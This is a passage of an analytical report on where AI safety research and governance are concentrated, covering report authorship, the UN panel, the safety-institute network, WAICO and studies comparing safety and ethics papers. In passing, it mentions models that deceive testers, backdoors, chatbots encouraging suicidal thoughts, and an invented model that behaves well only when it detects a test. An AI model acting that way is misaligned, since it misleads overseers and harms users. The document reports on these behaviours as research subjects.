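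The difference in roles matters because the panel gave "technical feedback only". The writers considered comments from panel members and other reviewers but had full discretion over the content, and the chair had final responsibility. One result of that discretion is the report's scope, which in 2026 no longer includes bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. Bengio writes in the foreword that this change followed extensive consultation. The published list does not show whether advisers from Nairobi and Jakarta supported it or objected and were overruled.

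Judged by their employers, the report's 33 writers resemble the community that grew out of Oxford and the Bay Area more than the wider research field. By ETO's broad count, organisations in China, India and Japan contributed to nearly a third of the leading countries' safety papers, but only one of the writers (3%) has an employer in any of those countries. That share is much closer to the count of staff at dedicated safety organisations, where Chinese groups had 4% of the total. A list of employers does not show where the writers come from, and some of them may have grown up in Lagos or Delhi.

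*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a Chinese report, shows the same pattern in reverse. It was produced for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. One of the study's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge, and the contributors include people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, Brazil's Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul and the University of Southampton. But all 14 members of the writing group work for Chinese institutions or for the conference itself.

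Both cases suggest that the host tends to supply the drafters. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila run the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and nine of the secretariat's 14 named staff work for the British institute. The *Singapore Consensus*, which has many Chinese and Singaporean contributors, fits the pattern less well. Three documents are a small sample, and a secretariat may simply recruit people it already knows. But if the pattern is general, a university in Nairobi would gain more influence over such a report by running its secretariat than by nominating another adviser.

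### The UN's scientific panel

*Governing AI for Humanity* recommended, among other measures, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The advisory body behind the report wanted experts who would serve in a personal capacity, publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and write shorter papers on urgent subjects. It had in mind the similar panel in climate science, which gives governments evidence and leaves the negotiating to them. The General Assembly later set the terms of reference for the AI panel, which can advise all governments but has no power to instruct them.

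The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 40 people from all five of the UN's regional groups. Bengio is co-chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Fifteen members are nationals of Western countries, not counting Russia, Israel and Türkiye as Western, so most of the panel is from outside the West. China, the United States and Germany have two members each, and no country has more.

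Counted by workplace instead of nationality, a little over half of the panel's 40 members are Western. All 15 Western nationals work for Western employers, and six of the other 25 members hold posts at universities in North America or Europe, which makes 21. Two more could be counted either way. Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler in the Philippines but is also a professor at Columbia University in New York, and Bilal Mateen of Pakistan works for PATH, a health organisation with headquarters in Seattle. By the same measure, 30 of the 33 writers of the International AI Safety Report are Western. Workplace is the fairer basis for comparing the two groups, since the report's list does not give nationalities.

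Eight members are African. Four of them work at Western universities: Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. Only two hold their main post at an African university: Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda. Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs the company CoastGIS. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads a laboratory in Kenya that belongs to Microsoft, an American company.

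A researcher's nationality is a rough guide to which languages and public institutions they know from experience, and it matters to governments that want someone from their region to take part. Their workplace shows who provides their salary and computers, who trains under them, and which laws and funders they have to satisfy. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may understand very well how a Dakar hospital would use a diagnostic tool, but the professor's doctoral students and laboratory are at Princeton.

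Neither measure accounts for people who work in two places. Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at Joseph Ki-Zerbo University in Burkina Faso and receives European research money in Luxembourg. Counting Bissyandé as only African or only European overlooks the ability to bring the concerns of one place into the institutions of the other, which may be the most useful thing about such a member. The measures also don't show who has influence inside the panel, where the people who draft the chapters may again matter more than the full list of members.

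Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel are involved in the International AI Safety Report. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are among its senior advisers. The report says its scope was narrowed partly to complement the UN panel, which it expects to consider broader concerns.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although both have national bodies for AI safety. Kenya News Agency reported that the United States was the network's first chair in November 2024. The UK Government announced in December 2025 that the United Kingdom would take over as coordinator.

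The network develops common methods for testing AI but cannot order companies to do anything. Its funding comes through its members' institutes, most of which are small. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, put the average institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen. They work for Eticas, which audits AI systems, and object that these institutes examine frontier models but do not monitor systems already in use.

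Membership in the international AI safety network gives Kenya a part in technical work otherwise done almost entirely by rich countries. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, reported in *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* that members agreed at the launch to base their risk assessments on six shared principles, including transparency and reproducibility. The network has since run joint tests. Japan AISI reported in a notice, *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, that ten countries took part, and that the second exercise tested models in different languages and the third tested AI agents. A Kenyan tester can point out that a translated question makes no sense in Swahili before the testing method becomes standard.

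The network's members do not have equal influence over the standards. The network's July 2026 guide builds on existing documents, and the UK AI Security Institute names an American one as the most notable. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that an earlier consensus among the members reflected many of the efforts of its AI centre, and that the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The three essays that accompanied the July guide came from the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. None of this shows that the other members disagreed, but an institute that arrives with a finished draft and experienced staff has an advantage over one that has to build its team first.

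Membership also does not guarantee access to unreleased models. An institute needs the developer's cooperation, which the American and British institutes were the first to get. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Kenya can therefore help design a test without having the right to run it on a model before release. Early access is the clearest practical difference among the network's members. It matters because developers can fix a fault more easily before release, and a fault found later may already have affected people.

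Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, thinks even fewer countries have real power. At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". On that view, most European governments are also outsiders. This is an exaggeration, given what Britain's institute does, but any count that treats the West as a single bloc has a weakness, because it includes countries such as Latvia and Portugal that do not test frontier models before release either.

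### New Delhi and the regional networks

The event where Thigo spoke was part of the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. A summit host can set the theme, invite the participants and ask companies for promises, but cannot enforce them. As host, India obtained the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to Abhishek Singh of the Indian government's AI programme, the companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on measuring performance in many languages. Singh complained that most tests are in English, whereas India alone has 22 official languages.

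On 20 February, a group of research organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network at the summit. Speakers in the transcript published in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Governments supported the launch, but the founders decide what the network does, and it has no legal authority.

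Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, announced five projects for the first year. Members would build tests for models in several languages, classify gender-related harms, and write guidelines for governments that buy AI. They would also develop evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs, and check whether existing language models are useful to doctors. Aneja argued that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that independent organisations close to where people use AI can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

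The buying guidelines are probably the network's best route to influence. A ministry that wants a chatbot for its clinics can refuse any product that has not passed a test in the local language, without needing a new law or anyone's permission. This only works if the ministry has a choice of suppliers and someone who can understand the test results. Funding is another difficulty. Microsoft offered infrastructure and data, and a Gates Foundation official spoke at the launch, but Aneja announced no core budget. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could keep up careful, community-led testing across thousands of languages, which is partly a question of who would pay.

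Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre and sits on the UN panel, warned that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to divide the work and focus on problems that cross borders. Small organisations have good reason to worry about the number of networks, since the same few experts may have to attend every network's meetings.

Southeast Asian governments have worked together on AI through their regional association, ASEAN, which issued a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and recommends more human control as risk rises, from very little for low-risk systems to constant control for high-risk ones. It also includes case studies and templates that companies can use to assess their own products. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, promoted an ASEAN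 AI safety network to add technical cooperation. ASEAN usually works by consensus and leaves enforcement to its members, so the network's powers and funding would depend on what national governments choose to give it. Those governments are at very different stages, with Singapore already having a safety institute and Laos still building basic digital services.

African and Latin American governments draft their own regional plans. The Africa Declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion fund for infrastructure and new companies, which would be far larger than any safety institute's budget if governments and investors paid into it. In Latin America, ministers who met in Chile in October 2023 set up a working group towards an intergovernmental council on AI, and they met again in Uruguay a year later. But governments in both regions lack authority over the companies that build frontier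 models, nearly all of which are elsewhere.

### Geneva and Shanghai

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026. It is the only forum described here that is open to every UN member. Under the original proposal, governments would exchange good practice, discuss the scientific panel's reports and voluntarily share information about AI incidents too large for their own agencies to handle. The Dialogue cannot pass binding rules. Governments and others consulted by the advisory body said that stronger functions, such as monitoring and enforcement, would first require a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for one.

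The Dialogue therefore lets many countries state their views without giving any of them the power to make decisions. The Geneva meeting showed the rival American and Chinese approaches but had no way to choose between them. The Dialogue could still matter over time, because officials who meet regularly learn whom to call when something goes wrong.

The UN's work on skills and equipment also depends on voluntary support. Zeng and colleagues mention a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary ways to finance it. One result is a network of training and research centres, and JKUAT, a Kenyan university, is a founding member. Membership may do more for Kenya's position than another seat at a conference, because a government without trained staff will struggle to draft anything in a negotiation.

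On 16 July, about a week after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian countries. With China, these add up to 29, so the group seems to include neither the United States nor any EU member. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It is open to all sovereign states, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026).

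Unlike the Dialogue, WAICO has a founding agreement and a permanent headquarters, and unlike the institutes' network, it has mostly developing countries as members. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and help keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, which could cover anything from training courses to a common safety standard. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to broad consultation and the principles of the UN Charter, but mentions no voting rules, budget or power to inspect AI models.

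WAICO's voting rules, funding and staffing will determine whether it spreads power more widely or moves some of it from Washington and London to Beijing. If each member has an equal vote and the budget does not depend on one donor, Laos or Pakistan could have more say over rules than any Western-led body has given them. If China pays for most of it and supplies the staff, the members may become advisers to a Chinese secretariat, much as the panel of the International AI Safety Report advises a British and Canadian one. China starts in the strongest position because it proposed WAICO, hosts it and is the only founder that builds models near the frontier.

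WAICO's main achievement so far is the signing. The conference that followed produced an action plan on development and another on ethics, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, over three times the number of states that signed. At the opening, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. The offer came from China, not WAICO, and may have been the most useful one made there for a ministry with no AI specialists.

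## Does the field's location narrow the risks it studies?

The second premise of the case against concentration is that it narrows or distorts what safety researchers study. The locations of laboratories can't settle whether this is true, because a laboratory in San Francisco could in principle study every kind of risk, and one in Nairobi could work only on the problems that interest researchers in San Francisco.

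"Narrow" can also mean four different things. Take lending software that rejects market traders because they have no payslips. Researchers might not study the problem at all. They might give it too little weight, so that a harm affecting millions of people gets only a handful of papers. They might study unfair lending at length, but only with American loan records and American law in mind. Or they might exclude the problem explicitly, by stating that their report covers only certain risks.

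These senses call for different evidence. A single paper on a risk disproves the claim that everyone left it out. Showing that a risk gets too little weight requires a view of how much it deserves, and people who disagree about the dangers of AI will disagree about that too. Studying a single setting does harm only if the results don't apply to others. Explicitly excluding a subject may do no harm if someone else covers it.

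### What safety rules take for granted

Orembo set out a detailed version of the premise in July 2026, three weeks after the UN's dialogue in Geneva. Orembo argues that the AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks, while many of the harms Africans already face come from ordinary products, such as credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of borrowing and government digital identity schemes that citizens cannot realistically refuse. Orembo accepts that the frontier dangers deserve serious attention, but thinks deployment risks go "systematically under-measured".

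Many safety rules rely on disclosure, such as a company's report on the faults of its own system. In a country with working courts, a data protection authority and an active press, that report can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or news coverage. Where nobody can act on it, the report achieves little. People who have always lived with such institutions may not notice that their safety rules depend on them, and few people from countries without them work in the field and can point this out. The field's location could therefore narrow the risks it studies without anyone intending it.

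Orembo gives examples but no counts. Silva provides counts from a comparison of the 2,182 safety papers from ten conferences with 4,226 papers on AI ethics. AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions people cannot challenge.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
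| use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Published safety research therefore looks at models much more than at their use. But Silva deliberately chose a narrow definition of safety, to match the one in company policies, and classified research on harms to people and groups as ethics. A study of how a lending program treats its applicants would almost automatically count as ethics. The classifying model also processed only titles and abstracts. The table is good evidence that work labeled as safety rarely deals with deployment, but it is too limited to show that nobody does such work.

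Silva's data also suggest that frontier dangers don't crowd out everything else. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with biological risk, deceptive models, tests for dangerous abilities or ways of controlling an untrustworthy AI. About 72% are about interpretability, attacks that expose a model's faults, or training models to behave as intended. Some of this work is meant to prevent catastrophes even if the abstract doesn't mention them, and companies and institutes test for weapons-related abilities without publishing at conferences, so 1.3% understates the interest in frontier dangers. Even so, most published papers are about more mundane problems than artificial general intelligence and its risks, which *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes as the subject of safety research so far.

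*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of academic publications, added papers found through 11 influential works, and narrowed about 2,800 candidates to 383. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was "noise and outliers", which includes image classifiers that fail on corrupted pictures or learn from wrongly labelled ones. Other types included attacks on a model, poor monitoring, and robots or software agents that act dangerously while learning by trial and error. The paper concludes that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering and that people can work on it without believing a catastrophe is coming.

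Their review answers people who equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, but it does little to answer Orembo. Nearly all of the eight types concern the behaviour of a model or agent, not the bank or ministry that uses it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose results apply only to one very specific use, which could rule out a study of a Kenyan lender's software. They finished their search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the review doesn't cover anything written since.

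The pattern is clearer in company policies. Silva looked at the frameworks in which frontier developers list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Most list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, which includes discriminatory results in ordinary use. NVIDIA is based in California and Cohere in Canada, so being in North America evidently doesn't stop a company from treating discrimination as a safety issue.

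### Two reports with Bengio in the chair

Two reports published in 2026, the International AI Safety Report and one from the UN's scientific panel, look at first like a test of whether a group's membership affects which risks it covers. Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the panel. Nearly all of the first report's writers work in the West, compared with only a little over half of the panel's members.

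The safety report is the narrower of the two. Bengio and colleagues openly chose to limit it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. It covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio explains that they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage because so much about the frontier is uncertain that careful analysis is especially valuable there.

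The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers a much wider range of subjects, with chapters on human rights, the economy, the environment, and culture and child safety. The panel discusses AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the use of fake pornography to intimidate female journalists, and chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts. The panel still takes up catastrophic risks, including models that deceive their testers. When the United Nations (2026) launched the report, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa, the other co-chair, warned of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species".

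The two groups had different jobs, so the panel's more international membership may not explain the difference in scope. Governments at Bletchley asked for evidence about general-purpose AI, while the UN General Assembly asked its panel for a regular assessment of AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their scope partly to complement the panel's work. The panel has a large exclusion of its own, military AI, because the General Assembly confined it to civilian matters, not because of where its members live.

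Both editions of the safety report had the same chair and the same mandate from Bletchley, but the second dropped bias and other subjects that the 2025 edition had covered. The project stayed in the same place while its scope narrowed within a year, so location alone can't have caused the change, though it may have made the narrower scope easier to accept.

### Evidence from a few rich countries

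Even the most diverse panel has to work with the research that exists. The United Nations panel found that evidence on AI's impacts comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies favour advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. It gives no count to support this, but its examples show why the setting matters. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. Results that differ this much between two rich countries are not a safe guide to Ghana, where a large share of people work informally.

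A medical example supports Orembo's point about institutions. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a network of clinics already existed to treat the patients it flagged. Without the clinics, the software would have detected the disease but not prevented blindness. The panel concludes that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings, instead of the model alone.

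Of the four senses of "narrow", the best supported is that researchers study many of the relevant harms, but mostly in a few rich countries. It is harder to say whether the researchers' location is the cause. Another possible cause is the availability of data. Labour economists need detailed employment records, and Denmark has unusually good ones, so an economist in Accra who wanted to publish quickly might use them too. Orembo hints at this cause by including formal labour markets that generate records in a list of things that safety rules take for granted. Where the records don't exist, hiring local researchers would help only if somebody also paid to collect the data.

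### A concentrated field that studies other harms

Research on discrimination comes from the same places as the rest of the field, which one would not expect if concentration made researchers overlook discrimination. *Whose fairness?*, led from the Center for AI Research Nepal, collected 692 publications on AI bias, nearly all from 2015 or later, on subjects from medicine to language models and product recommendations. American researchers led 48.7% of them.

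The team also calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It would be 0 if every country had led the same number of papers and close to 1 if one country had led them all. Across the 52 countries that contributed, it was 0.78. This understates the inequality because it leaves out countries with no papers. Including the remaining UN members would raise the figure to about 0.94.

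Bias research is more American than safety research by a comparable measure. At least one American institution contributed to 56% of the 692 papers, compared with 30% of the safety-related articles that ETO counted for 2018 to 2023. The two collections differ too much in size and sources for an exact comparison, and the paper acknowledges that the Nepali team's databases over-represent English-language work and richer countries. But the gap is large, and it is evidence against the idea that American researchers ignore bias because they are American.

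Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, tops ETO's list for safety articles and also has the largest share of first-author work in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and methods to the rest of the bias literature. This is the strongest evidence against the simple form of the second premise, that researchers in a few American cities overlook harms like discrimination entirely.

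The premise may still be partly right, because bias research may be narrow in a different sense, teaching researchers mostly about discrimination in the United States. American institutions led 58.3% of the papers on general fairness, and researchers elsewhere then use the tests and categories from those papers. The paper gives the example of eye contact, which often suggests confidence in Western countries but can seem disrespectful in Japan. An interview-scoring program that rewards eye contact could pass an American fairness test and still treat Japanese applicants unfairly. By Silva's count, only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1%, are mainly about the Global South or colonial history.

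*Whose fairness?* also gives some evidence for the second premise. Chinese institutions led about 17% of the papers on language models and on recommender systems, which choose what a user of an online shop or video service sees next, but only 1.3% of those on general fairness. The researchers measured the link between country and topic with Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Across the 11 countries that had led at least ten papers, it was 0.23, which they call weak to moderate. So researchers in different countries favour somewhat different topics, though the statistic can't show why. China has huge online shops and video services, and their business may explain the interest in recommender systems better than anything about Chinese researchers.

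### What African governments emphasise

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that African governments would put deployment risks at the top of the agenda if they had more say, although Orembo's argument might suggest they would. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. Every strategy strongly emphasised economic development. Iluobe and Selvan rated six of the 13 national strategies, including those of Egypt, Senegal and Zambia, as giving low prominence to safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's as giving it high prominence.

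The risks the documents did cover were mostly immediate, such as disinformation, cybercrime, biased software and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy also covered the power of large platforms and foreign control of local data. But the documents contained little about the concentration of power through AI, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of frontier models. Iluobe and Selvan call these "structural" risks. They differ from model risks because a country can become dangerously dependent on a foreign system even when the system works perfectly.

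These results suggest that place affects priorities, since African governments worry about different risks from the safety institutes. They also suggest that African governments overlook some risks themselves. An agenda written in Addis Ababa might also be narrow, with more attention to disinformation and less to loss of control, so a mixed group would cover more risks than either African governments or the safety institutes would alone.

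Official documents reflect the views of governments, however, not researchers, and they exist partly to attract investors. Iluobe and Selvan graded the texts by hand and had to leave some out because of translation problems. They think a lack of money explains part of the pattern, since a ministry that can't provide its hospitals with reliable electricity will put distant risks second. They also point to research showing that large technology firms help shape which issues governments treat as priorities. If that is right, companies in California may have contributed to the optimism in some African strategies.

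### Safety and ethics as separate circles

Many of the harms that Orembo lists already have a research literature in AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. Only the ethics papers used words connected with injustice, racial disparity or "recourse", a person's ability to contest an automated decision. The claimant in Orembo's example of automated welfare lacks recourse. Catastrophic risk and "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, appeared only in the safety papers. Both sets of papers covered misuse, flawed benchmarks and the difficulty of explaining a model's output.

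Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety papers seldom discussed each other's work. They used a language model to rate each paper and classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field in any depth; 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to it. They took the ethics papers from two conferences and many of the safety papers from known laboratories. This selection exaggerates the difference in subject matter because it contains few papers that fall between the two fields.

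Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keyword lists to find papers on safety or ethics in the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then checked the matches with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. They drew a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. A safety researcher could reach an ethics researcher within five co-authorship links in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

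The study also found that the best-connected 1% of authors carried 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9% after random shuffling. Most of the apparent dependence on a few individuals therefore comes from the general shape of the network. In addition, 51% of the researchers in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields at some point, though sharing a word takes much less commitment than sharing a project. There seems to be a real divide between the fields, with many people who know something of both sides.

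This divide matters to the second premise because it separates researchers who work in the same countries, attend the same conferences and sometimes belong to the same universities. Roytburg and Miller think the obstacles are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, moving a safety laboratory from London to Lagos might change less than having its staff work alongside ethics researchers who are already in London.

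The separation can lead safety researchers to overlook faults in their own tools. Silva found several papers showing that filters for toxic language, and other methods meant to make models safer, treat speakers of African American English unfairly. The researchers presented these papers as ethics, so safety researchers who follow only their own literature could easily miss them.

### Funders, companies, disciplines and friends

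If location isn't the whole explanation, there are at least four others.

Donors' preferences, rather than location, may narrow the risks the field studies. Researchers who need grants tend to propose work that the field's few large donors already consider important. Most of these donors are American, so their influence can look like an effect of geography. Yet an American donor can fund a project on welfare software in Nairobi, and a donor who cares only about frontier models can fund a study of them there instead. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If donors' preferences are the cause, new offices in Africa with the same funding would reproduce the old agenda.

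Companies have reasons of their own to study some risks and avoid others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Legal risk may be one reason, since evidence a company publishes of harm by its own product could be used against it in a lawsuit.

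The five companies are American or American-owned, so comparing them with the universities changes the employer while keeping the country roughly constant. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found that they made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The employer makes some difference, but less than we would expect from the argument about company interests, since universities have no product to protect and neglected these subjects nearly as much. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some relevant work in both groups.

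Limited access to data may explain part of the universities' record. Companies keep the logs of what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots answer, and outsiders rarely see them. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to this information with privacy protections, which would help a university in Nairobi as much as one in New York. Some evidence is easier to get locally, however. A researcher in Nairobi doesn't need permission from a company in California to interview traders whom a lender has turned down.

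Academic discipline also narrows the risks that the field studies. Most safety papers appear at machine-learning conferences, where an experiment that runs on one computer and produces a score is easier to publish than a year of interviews at a welfare office. Chinese and American reviewers share this preference. If discipline matters more than location, Chinese and Western research on frontier risks should be similar, as Labenz noticed on his visit to China. Imitation could also explain the similarity, since Chinese groups openly take some Western safety organisations as models.

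The remaining explanation is the field's social network. Silva draws on work by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group of specialists who share methods and beliefs about what matters. Its members also share funders, a vocabulary and a commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, and they built much of the field outside universities. Someone who learns from friends which problems are important will probably choose to work on one of them. The effects of location and culture are hard to separate here, because the friends met partly through living in Berkeley or Oxford, but a newcomer in Bangalore can pick up the same priorities from a web forum.

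Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and a philosophy that stresses unlikely but enormous disasters. They offer some evidence for the role of commercial motives but mostly assert the role of the philosophy. They counted what researchers published, which does not show whether someone chose a topic out of conviction, for a grant or because a manager asked.

### How to separate location from the other causes

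A good test would change where people work and keep everything else as similar as possible. For example, a fellowship with 200 suitable applicants from Africa, Asia and Latin America could randomly assign half to work in Berkeley or London and half to stay at home. Both groups would have equivalent pay, the same computing budget and the same choice of mentors. Within each group, the fellowship would also randomly select who needs the funder's approval for a topic and who may choose freely. After two years, readers who don't know where the fellows worked would record which harms each fellow studied, in which countries and with what kind of evidence.

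If location narrows research, the fellows who stayed at home should study a wider range of settings than those who moved, whether or not they needed approval. If funders narrow it, the bigger difference should be between fellows who chose freely and those who needed approval. If all four groups produce similar papers, the likelier causes are training, mentors or the conferences where they all hope to publish. The experiment would still have a weakness, because a fellow in Lagos who wants a job in San Francisco afterwards has good reason to choose a topic that employers there favour.

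A cheaper study could compare offices of the same company in different countries, or follow researchers who move and see whether their topics change. Neither is as reliable as drawing lots, because companies choose what each office does, and people often move in order to work on something new. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* calls for sociological and anthropological fieldwork on the institutions and incentives that keep safety and ethics apart. Unlike a collection of papers, interviews would show which projects researchers proposed and then dropped, and why.

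## Shared blind spots and the benefits of working close together

Critics of the field's concentration worry that everyone on a review panel will overlook the same danger, while defenders of the clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area worry that panel members will know too little about the model they are reviewing. Both can be right because their worries apply to different hazards, and simple arithmetic shows when a mixed panel does better or worse.

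### Two invented hazards

All the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty reviewers in London check a medical chatbot before clinics in northern Nigeria start using it. The chatbot misunderstands a common Hausa description of chest pain, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing the error. If they work independently, the chance that all twenty miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Two people who have worked in clinics in Kano, a large city in the region, might each have a 60% chance of noticing the fault. If they replaced two of the original group, the chance that everyone misses it would fall to 0.95¹⁸ × 0.4², or about 6%. Replacing only one person would lower it to about 15%.

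The newcomers help because of what they know rather than where they live. Two Nigerian software engineers who had never worked in a clinic might have the same 5% chance as everyone else, and the panel would do no better than before. A British nurse with ten years' experience in Kano might do as well as a local one, though there are far fewer such nurses.

The advantage reverses when a hazard is easiest to see from inside an AI company. Suppose a model behaves well only when it detects a test, and the clues are in training records the company keeps private. If three insiders each have an independent 30% chance of spotting the problem, all three miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). Replacing one of them with an outsider who has a 5% chance raises that to 47% (0.7² × 0.95).

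The loss is large because the team is small. If twenty insiders reviewed the model, they would all miss the problem 0.08% of the time, and swapping two of them for outsiders would raise that only to 0.15%. Adding an outsider to the team of three as a fourth member would slightly lower the chance that everyone misses the problem, from 34% to 33%. So in this example, outsiders do harm only when places are scarce. Places are often scarce on a team with access to an unreleased model, but much less so on a public report with dozens of reviewers.

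These calculations assume that one warning is enough. On a real panel, eighteen people who see no problem may overrule two who do. The calculations also assume that reviewers notice things independently of one another, which close colleagues seldom do. Suppose all twenty London reviewers took the same course, and there was an even chance that it covered faults like the chatbot's. Each reviewer would have a 10% chance of noticing the fault if the course covered such faults, and no chance if it didn't. Each reviewer's overall chance would still be 5%, but the chance that all twenty miss the fault would rise from 36% to 56%.

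### Why like-minded experts add so little

Shared training affects estimates in the same way. Suppose n experts each estimate how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a government uses the average. Each expert's error has variance σ², a measure of how far the estimates typically stray from the truth. The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average is then

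σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

To derive this, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of experts. Averaging divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n². With σ² set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
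| 20 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

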